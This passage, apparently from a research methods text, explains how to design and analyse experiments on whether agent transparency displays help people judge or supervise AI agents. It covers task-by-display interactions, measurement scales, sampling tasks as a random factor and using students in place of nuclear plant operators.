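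Short then ran two experiments, in which 208 and 163 people used snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school. Some also saw the raw data, which tended to help more when the forecasts were less reliable, as in the vehicle experiment, but Short describes this only as a trend.

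## Telling a task effect from an interface effect

A single experiment, unlike pooled studies, can separate the effects of task and interface if it tests every interface with every task. The simplest version has two tasks and two displays, one plain and one transparent.

### The simplest crossed experiment

In an invented example, researchers randomly assign people to four groups, one for each combination of task and display. The table shows the share of decisions each group gets right.

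| | Plain display | Transparent display | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 70% | 82% | 12 points |
| Task B | 90% | 94.6% | 4.6 points |

The interaction is the gain in task A minus the gain in task B:

(82 − 70) − (94.6 − 90) = 7.4 percentage points

Each gain comes from comparing people who did the same task, so an easy task is not mistaken for a useful display. This gain could not be calculated for the nuclear simulator experiments because the agent and its displays changed together.

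Detecting an interaction takes more people than detecting a gain in one task. Suppose a display raises scores by half a standard deviation in one task and not at all in another. Researchers would need about 128 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain in the first task. They would need about 500 for the same chance of detecting that the two gains differ, because they must fill four groups and the random errors of all four averages add up. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that interactions of this kind, in which an effect shrinks but does not reverse, need surprisingly large samples.

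### One result on three scales

Even with enough people, the 7.4 points may not mean that the display is less useful in task B. People with the plain display were already right 90 per cent of the time in that task, so a 12-point gain was impossible. This ceiling effect can make a benefit look smaller in the easier task.

Odds avoid the ceiling, because they can rise without limit. The odds of a correct decision are the number of correct decisions for each wrong one. They rise from 2.3 to 4.6 in task A and from 9 to 17.5 in task B, so they nearly double in both. Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds:

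Task A: ln(82/18) − ln(70/30) = 1.516 − 0.847 ≈ 0.67

Task B: ln(94.6/5.4) − ln(90/10) = 2.863 − 2.197 ≈ 0.67

On this scale the interaction disappears. Measured by the relative reduction in mistakes, the display seems to help slightly more in task B, where mistakes fall by 46 per cent (from 10 to 5.4 in every 100 decisions), than in task A, where they fall by 40 per cent (from 30 to 18).

Rohrer and Arslan give a similar example with simulated data, in which a company offers mentoring to stop employees from quitting. Mentoring lowers the quitting rate from 46.0 to 32.1 per cent among on-site workers and from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent among remote workers. It is correct to say both that mentoring prevents more resignations on site and that it reduces the risk proportionally more among remote workers, by 76 per cent compared with 30 per cent on site.

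### Which interactions survive a change of scale

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why this matters for psychology. Researchers count correct answers to estimate something they cannot observe, such as how much a person remembers, but the relation between the two need not be linear. Loftus used made-up results in which people seemed to forget faster in one condition than in another, and interpreted them under four possible relations between memory and correct answers. The difference in forgetting remained under two of them, disappeared under the third and reversed under the fourth.

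Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres per hour saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Whether the two increases are equal therefore depends on whether they are measured in speed or in travel time.

Loftus showed that only crossover interactions hold on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Such a crossover could take two forms here. The transparent display might help in task A and do harm in task B. Or it might reverse which task has the higher score, for example if accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent in task A and from 80 to 82 per cent in task B. The change in task A is then larger on any such scale, because it spans the whole change in task B.

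*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) offers a quick check. An experiment with two tasks and two displays yields three effects: the display's, the task's and their interaction. The smallest of the three is always uninterpretable unless researchers know the right scale. The interaction in the invented example fails this check, because it is 7.4 points, while the display's two gains add up to 16.6 and the task's two differences to 32.6.

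Few published interactions are certain to survive a change of scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions from a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and put only four in this category.

Transparency effects are also hard to compare across tasks because the same percentage of correct answers may reflect different levels of understanding. Guessing, for example, might give 50 per cent in one task and 25 per cent in another. If so, even when the task with the lower score under one interface has the higher score under the other, this doesn't establish that the effect of transparency depends on the task. Only a benefit in one task and harm in the other would establish that.

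Wagenmakers and colleagues mention matching performance at the start as one remedy. Researchers could make task B harder until people with the plain display are right about 75 per cent of the time in both tasks. If the transparent display then brings them to 87 per cent in task A and 79 per cent in task B, the gain is larger in task A on any scale that the tasks share. However, the result applies to the harder version of task B, which may no longer resemble the real job.

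### Choosing the scale in advance

The right scale depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. A manager who can afford the display for only one task should compare the number of mistakes it prevents in each. Over 1,000 decisions, the display prevents 120 mistakes in task A and 46 in task B, so the manager should use it for task A unless mistakes in task B do over two and a half times as much harm.

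A designer may instead want to predict the benefit in a third task, where people are right 80 per cent of the time without help. If the odds rise by the same factor as before, about 1.95, they go from 4 to 7.8, or 88.6 per cent correct. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) argues on theoretical grounds that differences in percentage points vary more from group to group than ratios do. That is a reason to try ratios first when applying a result to a new setting, but the ratio may not hold for a particular display.

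The natural measure of how well people tell good advice from bad is d′. If half of the agent's proposals are right and people have no bias towards accepting or rejecting them, d′ rises by 0.78 in task A and by 0.65 in task B. A small interaction reappears, even though d′, like log-odds, has no ceiling.

Researchers should name their scale before they collect data, because otherwise they could easily pick whichever of the many scales gives the answer they hoped for. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction* (2023) recommends first choosing the measure that fits the hypothesis and then a statistical model that estimates it directly. Researchers often choose the model first, without noticing that it determines the measure. Logistic regression, a standard method for right-or-wrong outcomes, tests for an interaction in log-odds even when the researchers' question is about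 another scale. Reporting results on the other scales as well takes little extra work and helps readers whose decisions depend on a different scale.

### Keeping the interface the same when the content differs

The calculation assumes that "transparent" means the same thing in both tasks. This is easy to arrange when only the person's role changes, as in the vehicle experiment that kept the graphs and removed the recommendation. It is harder when one agent routes drones and the other schedules repairs, because a display designed for one task needs new content to suit the other.

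Researchers can still apply the same rule to both. For each proposal, the display might name one cause and its effect in the same number of words: "Storm on the route adds 14 minutes" and "Wear in the valve subtracts 14 days". Researchers should also match how often the displays reveal the agent's mistakes. If the drone display omits the faulty figure on half of the wrong proposals and the repair display on none, this difference in content will produce a difference in results between the tasks. But researchers should not equalise how much people *need* the information. A repair engineer who can hear that the valve is worn gains less from reading about it, and this is a task effect that the experiment is meant to measure.

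In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) quantified the information in explanations of how an agent scores the situations it might be in. The explanations simplified the scoring rule by grouping similar situations. The researchers measured each explanation's complexity in bits. Telling apart four equally likely groups takes two bits, and telling apart eight takes three. They also measured distortion, which is how far off someone would be if they predicted the scores from the groups alone.

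They tested these explanations in two settings, one about moving around a grid and one about collecting coloured samples. In both, workload was related to complexity, and a measure of people's understanding based on the features behind the scores was related to distortion. A second measure, based on how the agent should behave, was related to distortion only in the grid setting. Controlling the amount of information was therefore not enough to make the two settings comparable. The colour setting used more complicated pictures, which are a plausible reason for the difference, and Sanneman and colleagues advise designers to take care in how they draw such explanations. However, the task also differed between the settings, so it could explain the difference too.

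To check how well people understand the display in each task, researchers could show them screenshots after the main experiment and ask, without a time limit, what the agent took into account. If people answer 90 per cent of these questions correctly in one task and 60 per cent in the other, a smaller benefit in the second task may only mean that they had more trouble understanding the display. Asking the questions earlier would prompt people to study the display more closely during the experiment.

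Researchers can estimate the effect of display style directly by building two transparent displays for each task, such as one with symbols and one with text. In the invented results below, people with the plain display are right 75 per cent of the time in both tasks, and each entry is the gain over that baseline.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 12 points | 11 points |
| Text | 5 points | 4 points |

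If one team tested symbols in task A and another tested text in task B, they would find gains of 12 and 4 points and might conclude that transparency suits task A better. Comparing all four gains shows that the task makes a difference of 1 point and the style a difference of 7. If the gains for text had been 4 points in task A and 12 in task B, each style would have suited a different task, and neither the task nor the style alone would explain the results.

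### Separating content from clutter

A transparent display also shows more than a plain one. The extra material takes time to read, and its mere presence may make an agent seem more competent. A control display with equally long but unhelpful text has the same side effects without the useful content.

Suppose people are right 75 per cent of the time with the plain display, 70 per cent with the control and 80 per cent with the transparent one. The clutter lowers accuracy by 5 points and the content raises it by 10, for an overall gain of 5. In a second task the figures might be 75, 75 and 85. The overall gain is twice as large because the clutter does no harm, but the content still adds 10 points. Without the control display, researchers would wrongly conclude that people use the information better in the second task.

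*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) gives examples of both kinds of text from a study that taught chess tactics. For the same recommended move, one group read "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the computer had recommended it. Another group read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which they could use again in other positions. The useful text is three words longer, so a strict control would need padding.

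The same team ran a larger experiment on when to claim US Social Security, the state pension. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised on ten cases and then faced ten more without help. During practice, a third of them read useful explanations after each answer, a third read empty ones and a third read none. In the test, people who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than people who had read empty ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over people who had read none was not quite significant (p = 0.07), although they earned larger bonuses for accuracy than either group. If the researchers had measured only errors, their conclusion about the explanations would have depended on which comparison group they included.

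People rated the empty and useful explanations as equally satisfying, so satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the difference. The explanations taught people a task rather than describing what an agent was doing at that moment, so it is safer to apply the study's design to agent transparency than its results.

Unhelpful text can itself affect how people judge an agent. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. A control display that makes the agent look foolish would exaggerate the benefit of the real one, so researchers also need the plain display to see whether the control does harm. The safest filler repeats true facts that people already know. An explanation borrowed from a different case would match the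 style perfectly but could mislead people about the current case.

### Separating the SAT levels

Experiments based on the SAT model usually add each level of information to the ones before it. Suppose accuracy is 70 per cent when the display shows only the agent's actions, 72 per cent when it adds the reasons and 80 per cent when it adds predictions as well. Predictions seem to have helped when the display already included the reasons. The experiment can't show whether they would help without the reasons, because no participant saw that display.

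A fourth display, with only actions and predictions, would test whether the predictions help without the reasons. If people using it are right 80 per cent of the time, the designer can leave out the reasons. If they are right only 71 per cent of the time, they need the reasons to make sense of the predictions. With a short deadline, this display would also test the idea in the SAT model that people in a hurry may not need the reasons.

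Testing each of the four displays with both tasks gives eight conditions. Reasons might help most when people judge a proposal, and predictions when they supervise an agent. A stacked experiment might not reveal this difference, because its only display with predictions also has reasons. Filler text can make all four displays the same length, so that the one with both reasons and predictions is not also the most crowded.

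Some combinations of information are impossible to show. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts of a household's electricity use, with language models standing in for human readers. The study added two kinds of information to the forecast, separately and together. One was how much each input had contributed, and the other was how accurate the forecasting model was. It tested a written explanation only alongside both, because the explanation repeated facts from each. A prediction can also contain a reason, as in "Arrives at 14:20 by avoiding the flooded road". Uncertainty cannot be shown alone, since it has to be uncertainty about something. Researchers can add it to the displays with predictions and compare each with the same display without it.

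### Changing only the environment

To test the environment, researchers keep the task and both displays fixed and change one condition at a time. Each condition can bring something else with it:

| Condition | How to change it | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Shorten the deadline on the same missions | People may stop reading the display altogether |
| Risk | Raise the penalty for a mistake | Small payments may not feel like risk |
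| Reliability | Make the agent wrong more often | The missions differ, unless researchers compare only those that all groups share |
| What the person can see | Hide or reveal the same items on the map | The decision itself may become harder |

The researchers must test both displays under both versions of the condition, or they cannot tell whether the benefit has changed.

Mazes are a suitable task for telling a task effect from an interface effect because a designer can make them harder without redesigning the explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes of different difficulty with an AI system that gave either its answer alone or its answer with an explanation highlighted on the maze. The researchers also removed features known to affect trust by always calling the system "the AI", giving it no human traits and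 not revealing how accurate it was.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment that varied which facts about a case participants could see. Some participants received counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the AI system to reach another result. When participants could see all the facts, those given explanations with a range of values relied on the system more than those given no explanation. When the researchers hid key facts, this difference disappeared because every group relied on the system in most cases.

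The Army convoy experiments seemed to show the opposite, that reasons made more difference when the map showed less. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the convoy comparison was about people accepting wrong proposals, while this one was about how often people relied on the system, whether or not they should have.

### A worked plan

In this invented experiment, an agent plans flights for a supply drone. In the judging task, it proposes a route and waits for the person to accept or reject it. In the supervising task, it launches the drone at once, and the person can stop the flight before the first hazard. The map, the routes and the agent's mistakes are the same in both tasks. Part of what distinguishes judging from supervising is that if the person does nothing, the drone stays grounded in the judging task but flies in the supervising task.

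The agent goes wrong by overlooking a hazard visible on the map. Each person uses one of four displays throughout, so nothing carries over between displays.

| Display | What it adds to the route on the map |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Text | A line for each hazard the agent considered and the delay it expects |
| Symbols | The same hazards and delays as symbols |
| Filler | As many words as the text display, with facts people already know |

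A computer randomly assigns 384 people to the displays, 96 to each. Everyone does 60 missions in each task, half with a 30-second limit and half with a 15-second limit. The agent is wrong on 20 of the 60, 10 under each time limit. Rarer mistakes would be more realistic but would leave too few to analyse.

Practice and fatigue could distort the comparison between tasks, so half of each group starts with judging and half with supervising. Half begin each task with the longer limit. Half judge one set of 60 missions and supervise a second set, and the rest do the reverse. This gives eight combinations, with 12 people in each for every display. The researchers can also compare the groups on their first task alone to check whether doing one task changed how people did the other.

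Before the experiment, researchers adjust the routes in a pilot study until people with the plain display catch about 60 per cent of the wrong routes in both tasks. This leaves room for improvement and makes an interaction between task and display less dependent on the measurement scale.

The researchers score right and wrong routes separately, counting how many right routes people let go ahead and how many wrong routes people reject or stop in time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) similarly separates under-reliance from over-reliance. The researchers calculate d′ and bias from the two scores. They also record decision times and workload, and finish with a comprehension test for each task.

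The main comparison, which they name in advance, is the gain in wrong routes caught while judging minus the gain while supervising, in percentage points. They calculate it for each style against the plain display and also report the log-odds. For the text display, they repeat the calculation against the filler.

If the difference between a person's scores in the two tasks has a standard deviation of 20 points, each comparison will have a margin of error of about 6 points. The researchers also decide what would count as no difference, say anything under 10 points. They can claim that the benefit is about the same in both tasks only if the estimate, plus or minus its margin of error, stays between −10 and 10. Lukassen and colleagues set a similar range of about 5 points either way. In their first test, the full set of information made no significant difference compared with the forecast alone,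 but they estimated only a 35 per cent probability that the true effect lay within the range, so the result was inconclusive.

| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| The benefit depends on the task | Both styles help more in the same task, and people understand the displays equally well in both |
| One style is poor | That style helps less in both tasks |
| The style has to suit the task | Text works better in one task and symbols in the other |
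| People lack time to use the information | Both styles help less with the 15-second limit, in both tasks |
| Extra words get in the way | People do worse with filler than with the plain display |
| The display only makes people more agreeable | They accept more right routes but catch fewer wrong ones, and d′ does not rise |

Real results may fit more than one row. Suppose text helped only people doing the judging task with a 30-second limit, while symbols helped in both tasks at both limits. The researchers should then suspect that the text takes too long to read while a drone is already in the air. They could check by giving supervisors 60 seconds. If the text then helped supervisors as much as it had helped the judges, the problem would be the combination of a wordy display and a short deadline, and a designer could keep the information but change its form.

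## Sampling tasks and settings

Suppose the supply-drone experiment finds that an explanation helps people more when they judge routes than when they supervise flights. It tests every display with both tasks, so a difference in display cannot explain the result. But it includes only one judging task and one supervising task, so the result could mean that explanations help more with judging in general or only with judging drone routes. Researchers often generalise from one or two tasks, though nobody would test a display on one student and one pilot and then report how students and pilots differ.

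### Tasks as a random factor

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this objection about studies of words in 1973. To test whether people read nouns faster than verbs, researchers might give 50 people 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Suppose they check whether the difference in reading speed is large compared with the variation between people, but not compared with the variation between words. A few unusually easy nouns could have produced the difference, and another list of words might reverse it.

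Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument to pictures and other materials in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). A factor is random if its items are a sample from a larger set that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and fixed if the researcher is interested only in those items. *Stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (2012) explains that standard analyses in psychology treat participants as random and stimuli as fixed.

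A company that wants a display for one job can treat the task as fixed. Anyone who claims that transparency helps people who judge proposals has to treat tasks as random, because the claim covers many tasks.

Suppose researchers test J tasks, with n different people in each, and everyone uses both the plain and the transparent display. The variance of the average benefit is

τ²/J + σ²/(Jn)

Tau (τ) is the spread of the true benefit across tasks, much like the τ in the prediction interval. Sigma (σ) is the spread of the benefit across people doing the same task, including the random error in their scores. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Adding people reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

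The table uses invented values, τ = 0.3 and σ = 1. The last column shows how often researchers who ignore the first term would report a significant effect, in either direction, if the average benefit across all tasks were zero. The intended rate is 5 per cent.

| Tasks | People per task | Standard error | False alarms if the analysis ignores tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.22 | 54% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.21 | 84% |
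| 20 | 10 | 0.10 | 16% |
| 20 | 100 | 0.07 | 54% |

If a study has only two tasks, recruiting ten times as many people barely changes the standard error but makes false alarms more common. False alarms increase because the researchers measure the benefit in those two tasks very precisely and mistake it for the benefit in all tasks. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* reports simulated experiments with words in which the false alarm rate was at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

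Judd and his co-authors recommend a mixed model, which estimates the variation between people and between items at the same time. It prevents the false alarms but cannot make up for a lack of tasks. If researchers have to estimate τ from two tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error on the average benefit is 2.8 standard deviations, which is too wide to be useful. If the true average benefit were 0.3, they would have about a 9 per cent chance of detecting it, however many people they tested. With 20 tasks and ten people in each, the chance would be about 83 per cent.

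### Spending a budget on tasks or people

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) describe this limit for experiments in general in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. If the number of items stays fixed, adding participants raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a ceiling, which can be far below 100 per cent. They cite one field in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items. They advise adding to whichever sample is smaller when people and items vary about equally. Adding 10 items to a sample of 10 usually helps more than adding 10 people to a sample of 300.

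New tasks are expensive, though. Someone has to build the simulation, write the instructions and design both displays. If building a task costs as much as testing k people, the number of people per task that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

n = (σ/τ) × √k

If building a task costs as much as 100 participants (k = 100), and σ and τ stay the same, this comes to about 33 people per task. A budget worth 1,330 participants then pays for ten tasks with 33 people each, giving a standard error of 0.11. The same money would pay for two tasks with 565 people each, but the standard error would be 0.21, so building ten tasks is better even at this price.

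Researchers should also test both displays in every task. Judd and colleagues show that this kind of design removes differences in item difficulty from the comparison, leaving only differences in how much the treatment affects each item. If each display has its own tasks, a display that happens to get easier tasks will look better than it is. The second study of the web-browsing agent had this problem because it used a different set of tasks for each way of summarising the agent's work.

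Making the tasks more alike lowers τ and makes a benefit easier to detect, but it also narrows the range of tasks to which the result applies. Judd and colleagues give the example of researchers who edit facial hair out of photographs before using them. Their results apply only to faces edited in the same way. Similarly, a set of 20 tasks that all offer two options and show the answer in numbers would give a precise average, but only for that kind of choice.

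### The missions are a sample too

The missions, traffic situations or pieces of code used within each task are also a sample, because the experimenter could have chosen many others that would have done as well. In the convoy experiments, each person saw only six wrong proposals. If one of them was unusually easy to catch when the reason was on screen, it could account for much of the benefit.

Giving each person different missions increases the number of missions without adding to anyone's work. Judd and colleagues compare two designs in which 30 people each give 15 responses. The experiment uses 15 items if everyone responds to the same ones, and 450 if each person gets a different set. The second design is always more powerful, provided that the researcher can find enough items. If not, three groups of ten people can each use a different set of 15, for a total of 45 items.

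A computer can generate almost any number of drone missions, but each participant should still see comparable missions with both displays. Nuclear emergencies and pieces of faulty code take longer to write, so the compromise suits them better.

Repeating experiments with the same materials has a similar weakness. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use a new but comparable sample of stimuli, and often a larger one. Repeating an experiment with new students and the old missions tests whether the result holds for other students, but a benefit that depends on a quirk of the missions will reappear each time. The Australian experiments on choosing vehicles are strong evidence that the fuller screen helps in that task, but even six such experiments cover only one task.

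### Choosing tasks

Nobody has a list of all the tasks that people do with agents, so a researcher cannot draw tasks from it at random. The next best approach is to list the features that might change the benefit and make sure that the tasks cover them. Previous experiments suggest these:

| Feature | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| The person's role | Judge each proposal | Supervise and step in |
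| Time | 15 seconds | Several minutes |
| Risk | A mistake costs a few points | A mistake ends the mission |
| Checkability | Only the agent has the evidence | The person can see what the agent missed |
| Prior knowledge | New to this kind of problem | Has solved many like it |

Five features with two versions each give 32 combinations. A balanced half of them, 16 tasks, is enough to estimate each feature's effect separately, as long as no feature always appears with another. The experiment on everyday plans lacked this balance because only its high-risk tasks had flawed plans.

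Watching without acting is not in the table because it needs a different measure of success. Checking an agent's finished work would be a useful third role. Agents built on language models are convenient for this research because the same agent can book a trip or edit code with the same log format.

Researchers may also unintentionally pick tasks that suit their display. To prevent this, several people who have not seen the display could each propose tasks for every combination, and a computer could choose among them.

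### Predicting the benefit in tasks held back

Once the results are in, the researchers can describe the benefit in task j as

bⱼ = β₀ + β₁x₁ⱼ + … + β₅x₅ⱼ + uⱼ

Here b is the benefit, each x records which version of a feature the task has, each β is the difference that feature makes, and u is the part of the benefit that the features don't explain. With 16 tasks and six β values to estimate, the model can fit the data well by chance. A better test is to predict the benefit in tasks that were not used to fit the model.

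The researchers could fit the model to 15 of the 16 tasks, predict the results on the remaining one, and repeat this for each task. They need to hold back whole tasks because predicting how new people will do on a familiar task is much easier, and success at it is weak evidence that the model can predict results on new tasks.

The model also has to predict better than a simple baseline that assigns the average benefit to every task. If the true benefits have a spread of 0.3, the baseline's typical error will be about 0.3. If the five features explain half of the variance, a model with accurate β values will have a typical error of about 0.21. Error in measuring the benefit itself raises both figures. With 100 people in each task, they would be about 0.32 and 0.23, a difference that researchers could hope to detect. With ten people in each, they would be about 0.44 and 0.38, and the model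 would look almost worthless even though its β values were accurate. Testing the model's predictions therefore takes more people per task than estimating an average benefit does.

The difficulty of the test also depends on which tasks the researchers hold back. If they leave out one supervising task at a time, the model can still learn from the others. Training it only on judging tasks and then using it to predict all the supervising ones tests whether it can be used for a role that nobody has studied. Most designers want to know this, but the model is much more likely to fail this test.

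### Experiments built to cover a whole space

Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues have proposed that behavioural scientists routinely work this way, an approach they call integrative experiment design. Researchers first describe the space of possible experiments on a question, with one dimension for each feature that could vary. They then sample experiments from across that space and judge theories by how well they predict the results of experiments not yet run. Almaatouq and colleagues argue that separate experiments now differ in so many unrecorded ways that their results cannot be combined, a complaint that applies well to transparency research.

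In 2018, Beth Baribault and colleagues tried a related method, which they call a metastudy. Researchers randomise many features of the procedure at once, including ones that experimenters normally fix by habit. Baribault's team used it to repeat a study of subliminal priming, which tests whether words shown too briefly to notice can influence people. In a transparency study, a computer could randomly set the deadline, the agent's reliability, the number of options, the colours and the position of the explanation for each small group of participants. Researchers would then estimate the benefit of transparency across all these versions and look for features that change it.

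When Almaatouq and colleagues published their proposal, other researchers replied in the same journal. Some disputed that experiments done one at a time were failing, and others doubted that the proposal would work. Three of the difficulties they raised matter here.

The list of features may leave out an important one. Researchers can detect the omission if predictions stay poor even with plenty of data, but only when the missing feature varies in the sample. If every sampled task has only one correct answer, for example, they can't tell from poor predictions that the findings may be limited to such tasks.

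A second worry is that the method replaces theory with a search for patterns. Almaatouq and colleagues intend the experiments to test theories, and researchers also need some theory to decide which features to vary. The SAT model, for instance, gives a reason to vary time pressure. Still, a model that predicts well may not explain why checkability matters, and a designer with an unusual task will want an explanation.

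The third difficulty is the effort that testing takes. Researchers can realistically test hundreds of versions of a short online task, but not of a reactor simulator task. They can save effort by running each new experiment where the current model's predictions are least certain, but they still need tasks that a computer can vary automatically.

Randomising everything will produce some absurd combinations, such as a long written explanation with a five-second deadline, and these will pull the average benefit down. That average is therefore of little interest. It is better to use the data to find where the benefit is large, where it disappears, and which of those conditions occur in real jobs.

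### Carrying a result to a known setting

Sometimes a designer has a particular setting in mind and knows how it differs from the experiment. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when it is possible to adjust for such differences, a problem they call transportability. In the simplest case, the new setting contains the same kinds of situation in a different mix, and the benefit there is

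B* = Σ b(z) × p*(z)

where b(z) is the benefit that the experiment found in situations of type z, and p*(z) is the share of such situations in the new setting.

Take an invented version of the collision-avoidance displays. The explanation raises correct decisions by 2 percentage points in open water and by 10 points when a buoy or another ship limits the available room. Half of the experiment's encounters were of each type, so its average benefit was 6 points. A control centre where only a fifth of encounters are restricted should expect

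0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points

The calculation works only if the experiment included every type of situation that occurs in the new setting, the designer knows how common each type is there, and the benefit within each type is the same in both settings. The last condition is by far the hardest to check. Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every point at which the two settings may differ. Reweighting works if the only mark is on the mix of situations, but not if there is also a mark on how people turn the information into decisions.

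The third condition can easily fail when agents differ in reliability. A researcher could take the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice from one experiment and reweight them for an agent that errs more often. This assumes that people treat each piece of advice the same way however often the agent is wrong. In the Australian experiment that varied reliability, people using the high-transparency screen caught a larger share of the wrong advice when the agent was less reliable. If that difference is real, people adjust to the agent's reliability, and the reweighted figures would be wrong.

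Researchers also cannot use this simple formula to reweight by anything that the display changes. Viewing time is one example, because people look at the screen for longer when the explanation is longer.

Changing the interface breaks the third condition, because the values of b(z) describe the benefit of the old display. If the control centre builds its own display with more text, the benefit might be 0 in open water and 4 points in restricted water, and the true average would be 0.8 points instead of 3.6. Reweighting the old results could not show this, because nobody has measured the new display in any type of encounter. A designer who wants to apply the same design principle to a new display needs evidence from several displays. Different teams could each build a display from the same brief, and the researchers could then treat displays as another random factor, as with tasks.

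### Students in place of operators

Researchers already sample many people, though not many tasks or settings, but most of those people are students. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied whether students can stand in for control-room operators. Its researchers worked with the University of Central Florida on an approach called "equal but different", which simplifies the job until students find it about as demanding as operators find the real one.

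In *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator*, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) used simplified control panels and three kinds of step from emergency procedures. Checking means looking once to see whether a component is in the right state. Detection means watching a gauge until it changes. Response implementation means finding a control and operating it. Members of the research team played the other crew members from a script.

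The students' average workload ratings fell between 30 and 40 out of 100, depending on the conditions. The more experienced group gave similar ratings for detection (37.5) but lower ones for checking (23.7) and response implementation (25.0). Hughes and colleagues care more about matching the pattern than the averages, and in both groups detection was the most demanding kind of step.

This is the right standard for transparency because a student may be slower and less accurate than an operator with either display and still show correctly which display is better. But the NRC compared kinds of step and did not vary how much an agent explained. Students and operators may both find it hard work to watch a gauge but differ in how much they gain from an explanation, since operators may already know the information in it.

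*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed three of these experiments. It compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same touchscreen simulator, and with 30 experts on a simulator with physical controls. Students and experts on the touchscreen simulator reported similar workload, but the two groups of experts differed. About 8 per cent of the students and one of the 18 experts on the touchscreen simulator rated their overall workload as high, compared with 12 of the 30 experts who used physical controls.

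The difference between simulators may be due to the procedure, because the experts on the physical panels also had to follow many more steps (69 instead of 12). The result therefore doesn't establish that the setting matters more than the people in it. Lin and colleagues also used a test that treats the 18 experts' ratings as exact, which makes the evidence for a difference look stronger than it is. A test that allows for chance in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.03.

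The similarity between students and experts is uncertain for the same reason. With groups of 71 and 18, the margin of error on a difference is about half a standard deviation, so the groups could differ even if the study found no difference. The students were also about 25 years younger on average, and an effect of age could hide an effect of experience.

Workload questionnaires may mislead for both students and operators. A later NRC reanalysis found that both groups rated their workload lower than physiological measures indicated. Both groups also had to make repeated attempts to carry out some actions. Students may be good at revealing controls that are hard to use, because that difficulty does not depend on knowing how a reactor works.

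Students are of no use for testing problems that require expertise. Hughes and colleagues limit the method to procedures that people can learn quickly, and they exclude tasks that require an understanding of the plant. They noticed that some experts, on seeing a gauge below its limit, waited to see whether it would rise again before reporting it. A student following the instructions would not think to do this. If an agent's explanation is meant to help a crew diagnose an unfamiliar fault, only people who could diagnose the fault themselves can test the explanation fairly.

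Experience can also hurt performance. The best performers were student employees who had gone through about 30 sessions as members of the scripted crew. Former operators of other kinds of reactor had the most trouble learning the scenario, and some confused the colours and switch directions for open and closed. Habits from an old display may likewise hold back a professional who tries a transparent one for an hour. Researchers who use professionals to compare displays should therefore let them practise until their scores level off.

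A further problem with simplifying the job for students is that a short procedure gives the agent few chances to make mistakes. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had 45 students follow a 25-step emergency procedure with automation that either asked for approval or went ahead unless the student objected. The more independent automation produced faster responses in some kinds of step but not all. The automation was wrong on two of the 17 checking steps but never on the detection or response implementation steps, because there were only four of each. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would have caught errors in those steps.

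### From online tasks to working crews

No single study can include many tasks, professional participants and realistic conditions, but a programme in three stages can come close.

The first stage could run the 16 short tasks described above online, with 100 people in each. With the same τ and σ as before, the margin of error on the average benefit would be about 0.17 standard deviations. Each task would have a plain display and at least two transparent ones made by different designers. The researchers would fit their model, test it on held-out tasks, and drop features that don't improve the predictions. This stage is cheap enough to repeat if the first list of features is poor.

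The researchers would next choose three or four realistic simulators and publish a prediction for each before testing professionals in them. With 24 professionals in each simulator, the margin of error is about 0.4, so the results could distinguish a predicted benefit of 0.6 from one of 0, but not 0.3 from 0.1. The researchers should therefore choose simulators for which the model's predictions are very different.

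If a prediction fails, the cause could be the professionals' experience or the more realistic setting. To find out which, a study could have both students and professionals do the simplified task, then have the professionals do the full one. The NRC used roughly this arrangement with its three groups, but the scenario changed along with the simulator. If professionals don't benefit from transparency even in the simplified task, their experience is the more likely reason. If they benefit in the simplified task but not in the full one, something in the setting has removed the benefit.

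**Field trials.** An operator of real drones, ships or plants could introduce the display to its crews in random order and use the crews still waiting for it as the comparison. The number of crews or sites limits precision, much as the number of tasks does online. The agent's mistakes will also be rare. If 20 crews each make 500 decisions and the agent is wrong in 1 per cent of them, the trial will contain 100 mistakes, half with each display. The margin of error on the difference in mistakes caught would then be nearly 20 percentage points, even if the mistakes were independent.

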